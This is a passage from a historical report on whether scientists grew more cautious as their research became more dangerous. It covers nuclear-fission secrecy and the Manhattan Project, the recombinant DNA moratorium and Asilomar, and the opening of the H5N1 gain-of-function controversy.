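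Physicists became more secretive as their results became more dangerous, but Hitler was advancing at the same time, so the causes are hard to separate. The timing suggests that Hitler's advance mattered more. Fermi agreed to a delay within days of the occupation of Czechoslovakia, and editors accepted Breit's plan while German troops were overrunning France. Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier but felt that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". Szilard's proposals also let friendly laboratories keep working and exchanging results, and he was meanwhile urging President Roosevelt to support the research.

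### Did the graphite secret matter?

One famous withheld result was Fermi and Herbert Anderson's finding, in spring 1940, that carbon absorbs few neutrons. It mattered because a reactor that runs on ordinary uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was very scarce. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, sided with Szilard.

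In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg measured German graphite and concluded that it was unsuitable for a reactor. The Germans turned to heavy water and never got enough of it. Weart thinks that if Fermi had published his own graphite measurements, the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed".

In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024), Park, Herzele and Koeth dispute the usual story that Bothe's error misled Germany. They translated the German reports and recalculated the results. Bothe had overestimated how strongly his graphite absorbed neutrons, but only by about a fifth. The error came from a wrong value for another property of carbon, which Fermi also used. Most of the measured difference between German and American graphite was real, because the German graphite contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons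 strongly. Fermi's encouraging 1940 figure almost certainly resulted from mistakes in his experiment.

Within two weeks of each other in January 1941, Fermi in the United States and Bothe in Germany burned graphite to measure the impurities in the ash. Both found less neutron absorption than expected because some of the boron had escaped. A German colleague, Wilhelm Hanle, soon reported the boron that Bothe had missed. A German Army review in February 1942 acknowledged the impurity but called purer carbon "practically impossible" to produce. The Americans had access to an unusually pure raw material from Pennsylvania and the authority to take over a manufacturer's production.

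A published figure might still have encouraged the Germans to look harder for pure carbon. But by 1942 they knew about the impurity and gave up anyway, when fuel and raw materials were short and the army was interested only in work that would produce results soon. Grace seems about right in concluding that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may have made little difference because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

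Publication also mattered less than the protesters of June 1940 feared. Ord finds that countries that could have used the Berkeley paper seem not to have noticed it at the time. Withholding papers could also reveal secret work, since Soviet physicists guessed that the Americans had a bomb project when well-known names disappeared from the journals.

### What happened to secrecy after Germany's defeat

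Once the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, was under way, the government took over secrecy. Wellerstein (2013) writes in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* that the main purpose of this secrecy was to keep Germany from learning about the Allied effort. The Soviet Union learned a great deal through spies, who passed on thousands of pages.

After Hiroshima showed everyone what the technology could do, many physicists wanted less secrecy, which suggests that fear of the technology had not been behind their earlier secrecy. *A tale of openness and secrecy*, in Physics Today, describes how former project scientists who founded what became the Federation of American Scientists insisted that there was "no secret to be kept". Even Szilard and Teller later argued for open publication. This was a reversal by the standard set at the start of this report, but their reasons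 were not careless. They thought that other countries would work out the science for themselves, and many hoped for international control of atomic energy, which strict secrecy would make harder to arrange.

### A reactor under a stadium

Fermi's team started the first reactor on 2 December 1942 under the stands of a football stadium at the University of Chicago. The original plan was to build it in a forest outside the city, but a labour dispute delayed construction there, and Fermi convinced Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, that he could operate it safely in town. Compton did not ask the university's president. He later explained that the president, who was not a physicist, could only have said no, and that this would have been the wrong answer.

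Fermi took more care in running the reactor than Compton took in deciding where to put it. The team built it up in layers and measured the neutrons as it grew, so Fermi could predict when it would sustain a chain reaction. On the day of the test, he had the last control rod pulled out in small steps and compared each reading with his calculation before allowing the next step. One safety rod would drop automatically if the reaction grew too strong. A physicist stood ready with an axe to cut the rope holding another, and three men waited above with a liquid that would stop the reaction. Fermi let the reactor reach only about half a watt and soon shut it down.

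There was also a natural safety margin, because a small share of the neutrons from fission appear seconds late. This delay slows the rise of a barely self-sustaining reaction enough for people to control it. The Washington group had discovered these delayed neutrons in 1939, in the work that Szilard told the French was harmless to publish.

The project moved the reactor out of Chicago within months and put the far more powerful ones that followed at remote sites. Precautions increased with the danger, as expected, and the people doing the work designed most of them before anything had gone wrong. But because of a labour dispute and wartime hurry, the project had built its first and least understood reactor in a city whose residents knew nothing about it.

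### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942 a small group led by J. Robert Oppenheimer met to study bomb theory. Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion might be hot enough to start fusion in the nitrogen of the air or the hydrogen of the oceans. If fusion released energy faster than the surroundings lost it, the reaction would spread around the world. Oppenheimer took the idea to Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Compton's recollection that he thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

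Further calculations soon convinced the group, including Teller, that a runaway reaction was not possible. The best-known account of the reasoning is a report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller completed in August 1946, by which time the United States had exploded five bombs. They worked as follows:

1. They imagined a mass of air heated to some extreme temperature.
2. They estimated how fast colliding nitrogen nuclei would release energy. Where they were unsure, they chose the assumption that made disaster more likely, for instance that nuclei reacted whenever they came into contact.
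3. They calculated how fast the hot air would lose energy as radiation.
4. They compared the two rates. If losses exceeded gains at every temperature, the reaction would die out.

The calculated energy losses always exceeded the gains. The margin narrowed as the temperature rose, until losses were only about 1.6 times gains, but the bombs then under consideration could not heat a large enough volume of air to that temperature. Even so, the report concluded that the complexity of the argument and the lack of satisfactory experimental support made further work "highly desirable".

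The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959, after interviewing Compton, that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been higher than three in a million, and that the calculations gave a slightly lower figure. The story persists, but Hans Bethe, who had checked Teller's idea in 1942, rejected it in 1976, saying that there had never been such a probability because ignition was simply impossible. He had been less absolute soon after the war when, according to Time, he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely".

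The 1946 report gives no such probability, only a margin between gains and losses. One way to get a probability is to ask how likely the physicists were to have made a mistake. If one such calculation in a hundred contains a serious error, the chance of ignition given an error would have to be below 3 in 10,000 to keep the total risk below three in a million. Ord doubts that the physicists' chance of error could be put even as low as 1 percent, since their successors at Los Alamos made a major error in a somewhat similar calculation in 1954. He also objects that secrecy ruled out external review, and that scientists who wanted the bomb were checking their own work. Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the first test required extrapolating further from known facts.

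Still, this is one of the better examples of early caution. The physicists raised the alarm three years before the first test, without outside pressure, and relaxed because of evidence that later work confirmed. However, the check took only some theorists' time and delayed nothing. Compton's remark is the clearest statement from the period that fear of the technology should outweigh fear of Germany, but the calculations were reassuring, so he never had to act on it.

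### Three accidents

Physicists were much less careful with a smaller danger they handled every week. At Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, some of them brought nuclear material close to a chain reaction by hand to measure how it behaved. On 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian was working alone at night, against the rules, when he dropped a metal brick onto an assembly. A burst of radiation killed him within a month. The laboratory then tightened its rules, including the ban on working alone.

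Nine months later Louis Slotin was showing colleagues a similar experiment with the same piece of plutonium. He was using a screwdriver to keep two parts of the assembly from closing, and it slipped. He pulled the parts apart and probably saved the seven other people in the room, but he died nine days later. The laboratory then stopped doing such experiments by hand and ran them by remote control.

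Both accidents happened after Japan had announced its surrender, Slotin's by nine months, so the wartime race cannot explain these deaths. Habituation is a better explanation, because Slotin had done the experiment many times and each success made the method look safer than it was. Effective safeguards came only after two deaths, which makes this a case of learning from harm.

The third accident resulted from a wrong prediction. On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Ord gives the predicted yield as 5 megatons, equivalent to 5 million tons of TNT, but the actual yield was 15 megatons. Fallout injured many people on inhabited atolls and reached a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator died that September.

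The error made the fallout worse, but the planners had also been less cautious than their predecessors, even though the weapon was more dangerous. Before the 1946 tests, the authorities had temporarily moved the people of Rongelap, an atoll east of Bikini. For Bravo they left the islanders at home, although they expected an explosion more than 200 times as powerful as those of 1946. At a briefing a few hours before the test, they learned that some winds were blowing towards Rongelap, and they went ahead. They did not greatly enlarge the zone from which they warned ships away until after Bravo, and they continued the series of tests.

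### Who stopped when Germany dropped out?

Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared Germany would build a bomb. Otto Frisch, who helped start the British programme, said he kept working on the bomb because some German scientists had probably had the same idea. Albert Einstein, who had signed Szilard's letter to Roosevelt, said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

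Germany had concluded by the end of 1942 that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*. The Allies did not know this, and the uncertainty made them less restrained. In 1943, for example, some leading scientists began theoretical work on radioactive poisons because they feared that Germany might use them. The Allies' ignorance of their rival added danger, which is the opposite of the usual result in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, where knowing about rivals adds danger.

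By late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany had no serious bomb programme, so we can separate the fear of a German bomb from the fear of the technology itself. Scientists who had joined only to forestall Hitler no longer had a reason to continue, and those who feared the technology had a new chance to stop. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, resigned and sailed for England on Christmas Eve. In a 1985 article, excerpted by the Nuclear Museum as *Rotblat Account*, he explained why others had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some hoped that the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought that most had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

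Even Rotblat's departure may have had mixed causes. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argues that Rotblat was partly pushed out. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, worried that foreigners would take its secrets home, and Rotblat was still a Polish citizen. Rotblat had also stayed for months after hearing Groves say, in March 1944, that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

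Holdren called Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds in *Retrospective*, an obituary for *Science*. Ord cites an estimate that the project employed between 6,000 and 10,000 scientists. Even if a few others left quietly for similar reasons, almost everyone stayed, and the work continued at full speed after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

Opposition grew mainly in Chicago, where the laboratory had largely finished its part of the work. The CERN Courier suggests that the slower pace gave scientists there time to think about the post-war world. In June 1945 a Chicago committee led by James Franck warned of an arms race and recommended demonstrating the bomb without attacking a city. Szilard helped write its report. A panel that included Oppenheimer and Fermi considered alternatives to a military attack and reluctantly rejected them.

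On 17 July, the day after the first test, Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition to President Truman. They asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the terms of surrender and had refused them, and to weigh the danger of an arms race. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded Teller not to support it. According to the Nuclear Museum, Teller later said he was ashamed to have been talked out of "the right intention". The petition never reached Truman, and Groves dismissed many of the signatories, according to Ord. But the signatories asked Truman for restraint after they had finished their own work on the bomb, and nobody had organized a refusal to continue while it still depended on the scientists.

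### The hydrogen bomb

By the time of the debate over the hydrogen bomb, Germany had been defeated and the Soviet Union had replaced it as the feared rival. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, some scientists and officials called for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over the American nuclear programme, asked its scientific advisers for their view.

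The eight advisers who met in October, with Oppenheimer as chair, unanimously opposed a crash programme, although they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years. Six of them said that the United States should never build it, and warned that it might become a weapon of genocide. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted the government first to invite other countries to join a pledge against it. Both groups believed that the American stock of atomic bombs was enough to deter an attack, and the committee recommended making more of them.

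This is the strongest example of abstention in the period. Expert insiders thought the hydrogen bomb was attainable but recommended forgoing it because of what it could do. They were not offering to disarm, and the existing stock of bombs made the hydrogen bomb easier to forgo. They could only advise, and on 31 January 1950 Truman announced that work on it would go ahead.

Historians still disagree about whether restraint would have worked. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later argued that the United States could safely have waited, since it could have caught up quickly if the Soviet Union had gone first. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen an American halt as a trick or a sign of weakness. Sakharov is probably the better guide to how Stalin would have reacted, but York's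 argument holds even without Soviet restraint, as long as the United States had a large enough lead and could detect a Soviet test.

In early 1951 Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a much more promising design for the hydrogen bomb. At a meeting in Princeton that June, Oppenheimer and other former opponents supported going ahead. Bethe had turned down Teller's invitation to join the work in 1949, but he began helping after the Korean War broke out. He said later that he had hoped to prove the weapon impossible. He spent much of 1952 working on it at Los Alamos.

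At his security hearing in 1954, Oppenheimer explained why his opposition to the hydrogen bomb had faded. The 1949 programme had made little technical sense to him, but the 1951 programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". By then, Truman had also decided to pursue the weapon, American troops were fighting in Korea, and Soviet scientists might find the same design. But no new evidence had shown the weapon to be less dangerous. The people best placed to object dropped their opposition when it had become more likely to work.

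Some physicists still wanted to avoid testing the hydrogen bomb. In 1952 a government panel led by Oppenheimer proposed postponing the first full test while the United States sought an agreement with the Soviet Union not to test such weapons. Because each side could detect the other's explosions, a ban would not have required inspectors. Officials rejected the proposal, and the test took place on 1 November, with a yield of about 10 megatons.

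## Did biologists become more or less careful as recombinant DNA work advanced?

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms, such as a virus and a bacterium. Bacteria that carry the joined DNA copy it as they multiply, so researchers can make millions of copies of a gene and sometimes harvest the protein it codes for, such as insulin.

The biologists who developed the technique in the early 1970s competed mainly for credit. They had no wartime enemy and were not under military command, and few people saw commercial value in the work until 1974. Their case therefore shows more clearly than the atomic bomb project how researchers respond to danger in their own experiments.

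### One laboratory holds back

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. It had contaminated early batches of polio vaccine, and researchers had not linked it to cancer in people but could not rule out a link. Berg's group planned to join SV40 to bacterial DNA and put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

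In June 1971 Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, called Berg to object that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer genes from person to person. Berg at first found the objection outrageous, according to the Science History Institute's *Science, Interrupted* (2025). But he asked colleagues what they thought, and by the end of the year he had postponed that step indefinitely. He said he would have accepted the risk for himself but doubted he could accept it for the people around him.

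Because of the decision, Berg's laboratory missed a famous discovery. In 1972 Mertz found that an enzyme called *Eco*RI leaves "sticky" ends on the DNA it cuts, so that any two pieces cut with it join easily. Until then the procedure had needed six enzymes and probably could not have been done outside Stanford. Now, she said, a bright high school student might manage it. Mertz had made molecules that could have let her become the first person to clone a gene in bacteria, but she sterilized them. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how the pause gave an opening to Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). In 1973 they cloned bacterial DNA and then, with another of Berg's students, DNA from a frog. Cohen and Boyer got the credit, though they were not simply more reckless than Berg, since they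 avoided tumour viruses.

Routine laboratory safety was much worse than Berg's decision might suggest. Many molecular biologists had little training in handling germs, and some still sucked virus cultures into cotton-plugged pipettes by mouth. When Berg had his own staff tested, all had antibodies to SV40, which meant the virus had already entered their bodies, though none had fallen ill.

In January 1973 Berg helped organize a meeting on tumour viruses at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) quotes an exchange there about safety. Francis Black of Yale said that five or ten deaths might be acceptable given the lives that cancer research would save. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, answered that the dead could easily be people who had no part in the experiments.

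### From one laboratory to a moratorium

Boyer described his and Cohen's results in June 1973 at a Gordon Conference, one of a series of informal summer meetings for researchers. Someone called out that they could now combine any DNA. Two younger scientists asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards, and the participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences and ask it to study them. They also voted to publish the letter, in which they warned that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public.

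The Academy asked Berg to lead a committee. When it met in April 1974, one member, Norton Zinder, said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. In July Berg and ten colleagues, including Watson, Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of work:

- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that their kind did not already have;
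- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria.

"Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules" asked only that researchers "carefully weigh" experiments with other animal DNA. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting in early 1975.

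Nobody had the power to enforce the moratorium, and some scientists resented it, but *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) found that everyone complied. The field was small enough for Berg's circle to know most of the people in it. Berg and his co-authors had also kept the list of experiments covered by the moratorium short, partly so that others would accept it, and the wait would last only about seven months.

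This caution came just as the dangerous capability arrived. Grace found little sign that anyone had prepared for the hazard years in advance, although a Stanford student had proposed the technique and its medical uses in 1969. Once Cohen and Boyer had shown that the method worked, strangers began calling to ask for their materials. Berg recalled that callers would describe "some kind of a horror experiment" without having thought about the danger. Leading scientists became much more worried when less skilled ones could do the work, which may have been good judgment or professional vanity. Berg, Watson and Singer noticed that researchers tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his fears if the work had been his.

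In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method. Berg learned of it a few weeks before the international meeting and was furious, because the application could make the scientists' restraint look self-serving. Cohen said that he would not profit personally and that the university could use its licences to make companies follow safety rules.

### The Asilomar meeting

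About 150 people, nearly all of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975, with 16 reporters watching. Much of the programme was ordinary science. Alexander Capron, one of the few lawyers present, remembers scientists queuing at the only payphone to tell their laboratories about exciting results they had just heard.

On the second day a working group presented a detailed scheme for classifying experiments by risk. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, feared that its proposals would become law. Watson wanted to end the moratorium without such restrictions, and Singer asked him what had changed since he signed the letter. The conference recordings contain no reply from Watson. Sydney Brenner, from Cambridge in England, argued for a technical solution, breeding bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory.

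By the third evening the participants still had no agreement. Capron then told them that academic freedom did not include freedom to injure others. Another lawyer, Roger Dworkin, explained that they and their universities could face multimillion-dollar lawsuits decided by juries. The organizers wrote a statement overnight. By noon the next day the participants had agreed to end the pause and resume work under safeguards, though some experiments should still wait. Only four or five people voted against the statement, including Watson, Lederberg and Cohen.

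Biologists began this process because they feared the organisms, but they finished it partly because they feared lawsuits and outside control. Grace lists avoiding regulation among the participants' main motives. This motive pushed them towards caution at Asilomar, but it also gave them a reason to look more certain than they were.

### How the guidelines worked

An NIH committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the day after the meeting. It then spent more than a year writing full guidelines, which NIH released in June 1976. The guidelines matched each type of experiment to a combination of two barriers.

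The first barrier was the laboratory, which had four levels of containment, P1 to P4. P1 meant ordinary good practice. P2 added limits on who could enter and precautions against airborne droplets. P3 required safety cabinets and ventilation that drew air inwards. P4 was for the most dangerous material and required airlocks, sealed cabinets, treatment of all waste, and a shower for anyone leaving.

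The second barrier was the bacterium. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, which was already poorly suited to life in the gut. In an EK2 system, no more than one bacterium in 100 million could maintain the inserted DNA under conditions like those outside the laboratory. EK3 was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals or people. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama bred the first EK2 strain. It needed nutrients that the gut does not supply, and bile killed it, but it also grew badly in the laboratory.

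| Source of the inserted DNA | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Bacteria that naturally swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |
| Most plants | P2 with EK1 |
| Mammals other than primates | P3 with EK2 |
| Humans and other primates | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Animal viruses | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| The most dangerous germs; genes for potent toxins | Prohibited |

Stronger physical containment could make up for weaker biological containment, and vice versa, because the chances of escape and survival multiply. If a laboratory lets out one bacterium in a million, and one escaped bacterium in 100 million can survive, only one in 100 trillion will escape and survive. This holds only if the estimates are right, and the weakened strain used for biological containment later proved hardier than its designers had believed.

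Nobody knew which DNA was dangerous, so the committee ranked the risk largely by how closely the source was related to people. Biologists thought mammalian DNA was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect humans.

These safeguards were expensive. Researchers had to build or borrow secure laboratories, and P4 laboratories were very scarce. NIH could withhold grants from anyone who broke the rules. It investigated and penalized Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, after he tried recombinant DNA on two patients without permission in 1980. Private companies followed the rules voluntarily. Grace reports that they did so more strictly than most universities because they had more money for safety and more to lose.

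### Cambridge, Congress and an uncertified plasmid

Harvard University planned to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of its biologists objected, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, took up their cause. In July 1976 the city council halted P3 and P4 work for three months, a period it later extended, and appointed a review board made up mostly of nonscientists. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the research go ahead with some safeguards beyond those NIH required, and the council wrote the recommendations into law in February 1977.

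So the first outsiders with real power over the work reached roughly the same conclusion as the scientists, but were slightly stricter. The dispute did little lasting harm to research in the city. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that local rules helped the biotechnology industry operate in the Boston area, which now has the world's densest cluster of such companies.

Members of Congress introduced several bills in 1977 to turn the guidelines into law and extend them to private companies, but none passed. Many scientists who had supported the guidelines lobbied against the bills, and Cohen was among the most active. His new experiments suggested that bacteria could join foreign DNA to their own without a scientist's help. Senator Edward Kennedy, who had sponsored the most demanding bill, cited this work when he withdrew his support that autumn.

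Meanwhile researchers at UCSF had broken the rules. Several groups were racing to clone the insulin gene, and in January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a junior researcher, began cloning the rat gene with pBR322, a plasmid (a small loop of bacterial DNA used to carry genes). NIH had approved pBR322 but had not yet certified it, and Ullrich mistook approval for certification. The laboratory discovered the error on 4 February. By Yi's account it kept working with the clones into March and confirmed that one contained insulin DNA before destroying them. The group then reported cloning the gene with a plasmid that NIH had certified only three weeks before the experiment was finished, which made some people suspect that the published account was inaccurate. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

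The breach was probably harmless, since NIH certified pBR322 later that year. But the researchers, who had a rival close behind, could not have known this when they decided to carry on despite the rule.

### Why the rules loosened

NIH made the first major revision to its guidelines in December 1978 and then changed them about every three months. By 1980 it allowed most experiments with K-12 in an ordinary P1 laboratory. By about 1982 local institutions handled most of the remaining oversight.

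Much of the case for less caution came from the kinds of specialists who had been scarce at Asilomar. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts on infectious disease concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous gut bacterium. It lacks many of the traits such a germ needs, and adding a gene or two would not supply them all. Virologists who met at Ascot, England, in January 1978 concluded that viral DNA in K-12 would generally be less dangerous than the virus it came from. Biologists had also just found that the genes of animals and plants are interrupted by stretches of DNA called introns, which bacteria cannot remove. A bacterium that picked up a natural human gene would therefore seldom make a working protein from it.

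Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues at NIH carried out the most direct test. They designed it to imitate the accident that Pollack had feared, with mice in place of people. They used polyoma, a virus that infects mice easily and causes tumours in hamsters but is not known to harm humans. The test worked as follows:

1. They inserted the complete DNA of the virus into plasmids and into viruses that infect bacteria, and grew these in weakened *E. coli* under P4 containment.
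2. They fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected them into others.
3. They checked the mice for antibodies, which would show that polyoma virus had escaped from the bacteria and multiplied.
4. They gave other mice the virus itself, or its bare DNA, for comparison.

Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) reported in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* that injected bare DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the virus at starting an infection, though a thousandth of a microgram or less was still enough to infect a typical mouse. Mice that ate microgram quantities, at least a thousand times as much, stayed healthy. Live bacteria carrying one copy of the viral DNA infected no mice, whether injected or eaten. Some versions with two copies end to end, from which a cell can recover a complete viral genome, did infect mice when injected, but far less readily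 than the virus.

Critics thought the scientists had chosen a test they expected to pass. Grist, an environmental magazine, quotes a transcript in which researchers discussing such tests said that using known pathogens would make more scientific sense but would be a political mistake. One of them called it "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Grist also cites the historian Susan Wright, who says that the weakened bacteria gave some animals tumours and that NIH played this down. The charge of concealment seems too strong, because the group published tumour tests in hamsters in *Science* in September 1979. But the experiment covered only one virus and one species of bacterium, and it could not show what would happen if gut bacteria began to make a hormone or a toxin.

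Commercial pressure grew over the same years. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. Cloning the human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory, so Genentech had chemists build an artificial version. The strictest rules did not cover it because it contained no unknown human DNA. The chemists left out the introns so that bacteria could use the gene, so introns were no reason to think this approach was safe. In September 1978 the company announced that its bacteria had made human insulin, and the drug company Eli Lilly signed a contract to develop it. The insulin reached the market in 1982.

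Yi argues that by the late 1970s proprietary interests had overshadowed concern about safety and contributed to the relaxation. Berg believed that the prospect of commercial products made people lose interest in banning the research. It is also suspicious that some of the reassuring evidence was already available in 1975, when two British scientists told the Asilomar meeting that K-12 was unlikely to pass its plasmids to other gut bacteria. That evidence had not been enough to keep the rules mild.

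Even so, the evidence probably mattered more than commercial pressure. Genentech had already made insulin under the strict rules by changing its method to comply, so it did not need NIH to relax them first. Several industrial countries loosened their policies at roughly the same time, even though American companies led the commercial race. The experts at Falmouth also knew much more about gut infections than most of the people who had written the rules. Fredrickson, who directed NIH during these years, thinks the Asilomar debate had moved too fast for anyone to absorb the reassuring calculations. The polyoma results were less important to the first relaxation than people sometimes suppose, because they appeared in March 1979, three months later.

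Commercial and scientific pressure seems to have affected how quickly the rules were relaxed more than whether they were. In 1980 and 1981, some of the organizers of Asilomar proposed replacing the remaining mandatory rules with a voluntary code. NIH loosened the rules further but kept its committee. In the fifty years since Asilomar, nobody has reported a catastrophe from recombinant DNA. By the standard set at the start of this report, the relaxation was mostly not a reversal. The UCSF breach was a small reversal, because the researchers went ahead four months before the Falmouth meeting.

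### What did the caution cost?

LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the NIH committee, estimated in a foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the committee had set the field back by at most two or three years. Walters thinks what people knew then at least partly justified the delay. The worst mistake, in Walters's view, was that the 1976 guidelines included no clear procedure for revising them, so every proposal to relax a rule looked like an attempt to break it. By 1979 even Singer was complaining that NIH was moving too slowly.

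Some of the scientists regretted the episode. Watson later said he had been a jackass to sign the letter, and Cohen said its concerns came "out of thin air". They were right that nobody had data, but collecting data meant doing the experiments, and if the danger had been real, the first ones might have caused harm.

Whether the precautions would have worked against a real danger is less clear. Grace gives the example of an organism that escapes about once a month. If the organism causes stomach aches, containment that halves the escape rate makes the problem half as bad. If a single escape could destroy civilization, the same containment delays that escape by only about a month, and protection would have required stopping the work. The scientists did prohibit a few experiments, but Grace doubts that they would have given up a large part of their field because of a suspicion. They never had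 to make that choice, because evidence soon suggested that the risk was lower than they had feared.

### What Asilomar left out

At the opening session David Baltimore, one of the organizers, ruled out discussion of the genetic engineering of people and the military use of the technique. In an open letter, the activist group Science for the People said that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own, and compared the meeting to asking the tobacco industry to limit cigarettes. The organizers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wanted to discuss eugenics and control over research, but did not.

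Berg later said the omissions were deliberate. The meeting was short, and he thought it premature to debate speculative uses that were not imminent. The narrow agenda probably did make agreement possible. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, describes an earlier discussion that had no such limits. When Berg presented his plans at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, about eighty people argued over the ethics of genetic engineering until midnight, and Berg had little chance to discuss health hazards.

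The argument that such uses were remote is weakest for weapons. Cobb points out that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, could have explained that threat but was not at Asilomar. One working group did warn about military uses in its report and recommended a treaty to ban them. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after the meeting (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The Soviet Union had joined the treaty and sent scientists to Asilomar, but it was already building a large secret weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. Baltimore still thinks natural germs make better weapons than engineered ones. Even if he is right, the safeguards agreed at Asilomar protected the public only against accidents in the biologists' own work.

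Asilomar nevertheless became the model that scientists cite when a new technique worries them, as they did in later debates over influenza experiments and germline editing. In February 2025, about 300 people met at the same conference centre to reconsider it. Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) reports that the organizers deliberately invited a more varied group, including many young researchers from around the world. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, thought it had been right to gather the experts in 1975 because so few people could do the work. He now believes that researchers should not decide alone, and he doubts that such a meeting could succeed now that the tools are cheap and widespread.

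The participants also discussed dangers that the containment rules of 1976 do not address. Some researchers now want to release engineered microbes on purpose, such as bacteria that live in concrete and repair its cracks, so sealed laboratories and weakened strains would not help. Others wanted to discuss mirror life, which nobody has yet made. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who had recently joined a call for a moratorium on it, said that the meeting would consider safeguards for "technologies that barely exist right now".

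## Did virologists become more careful about making viruses more dangerous?

In gain-of-function research, scientists change an organism so that it gains a new ability or gets better at an old one. Most of this work poses no threat to the public. The dispute is about the small share of experiments that could make a germ with pandemic potential more contagious or more deadly. The United States government has defined that share differently in almost every policy since 2013, and virologists have long complained that the term "gain-of-function" covers too much harmless work.

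The biologists at Asilomar worried about creating a dangerous organism by accident, whereas the virologists in this case meant to give viruses dangerous traits, to learn how viruses might acquire them in nature. Since 2012 some of their work has stopped three times and restarted twice.

### A more contagious bird flu

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that passed directly from poultry to people in Hong Kong in 1997. In the early 2000s it killed about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it, compared with about 1 percent for COVID-19 in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). But it rarely spreads between people, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to spread easily.

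In 2011 two teams reported that they had made H5N1 more contagious among ferrets, which researchers use as a model for how influenza spreads in people. Ron Fouchier led the team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the team at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. NIH funded both projects.

The government had set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for such cases in 2005, after the anthrax attacks of 2001. The board saw the work only when the papers were ready for publication. In December 2011 it advised against publishing them in full. In testimony to a Senate committee, a former head of science policy at NIH called this recommendation unprecedented (Wolinetz 2024, *Oversight of U.S. Taxpayer Funded High-Risk Virus Research*).

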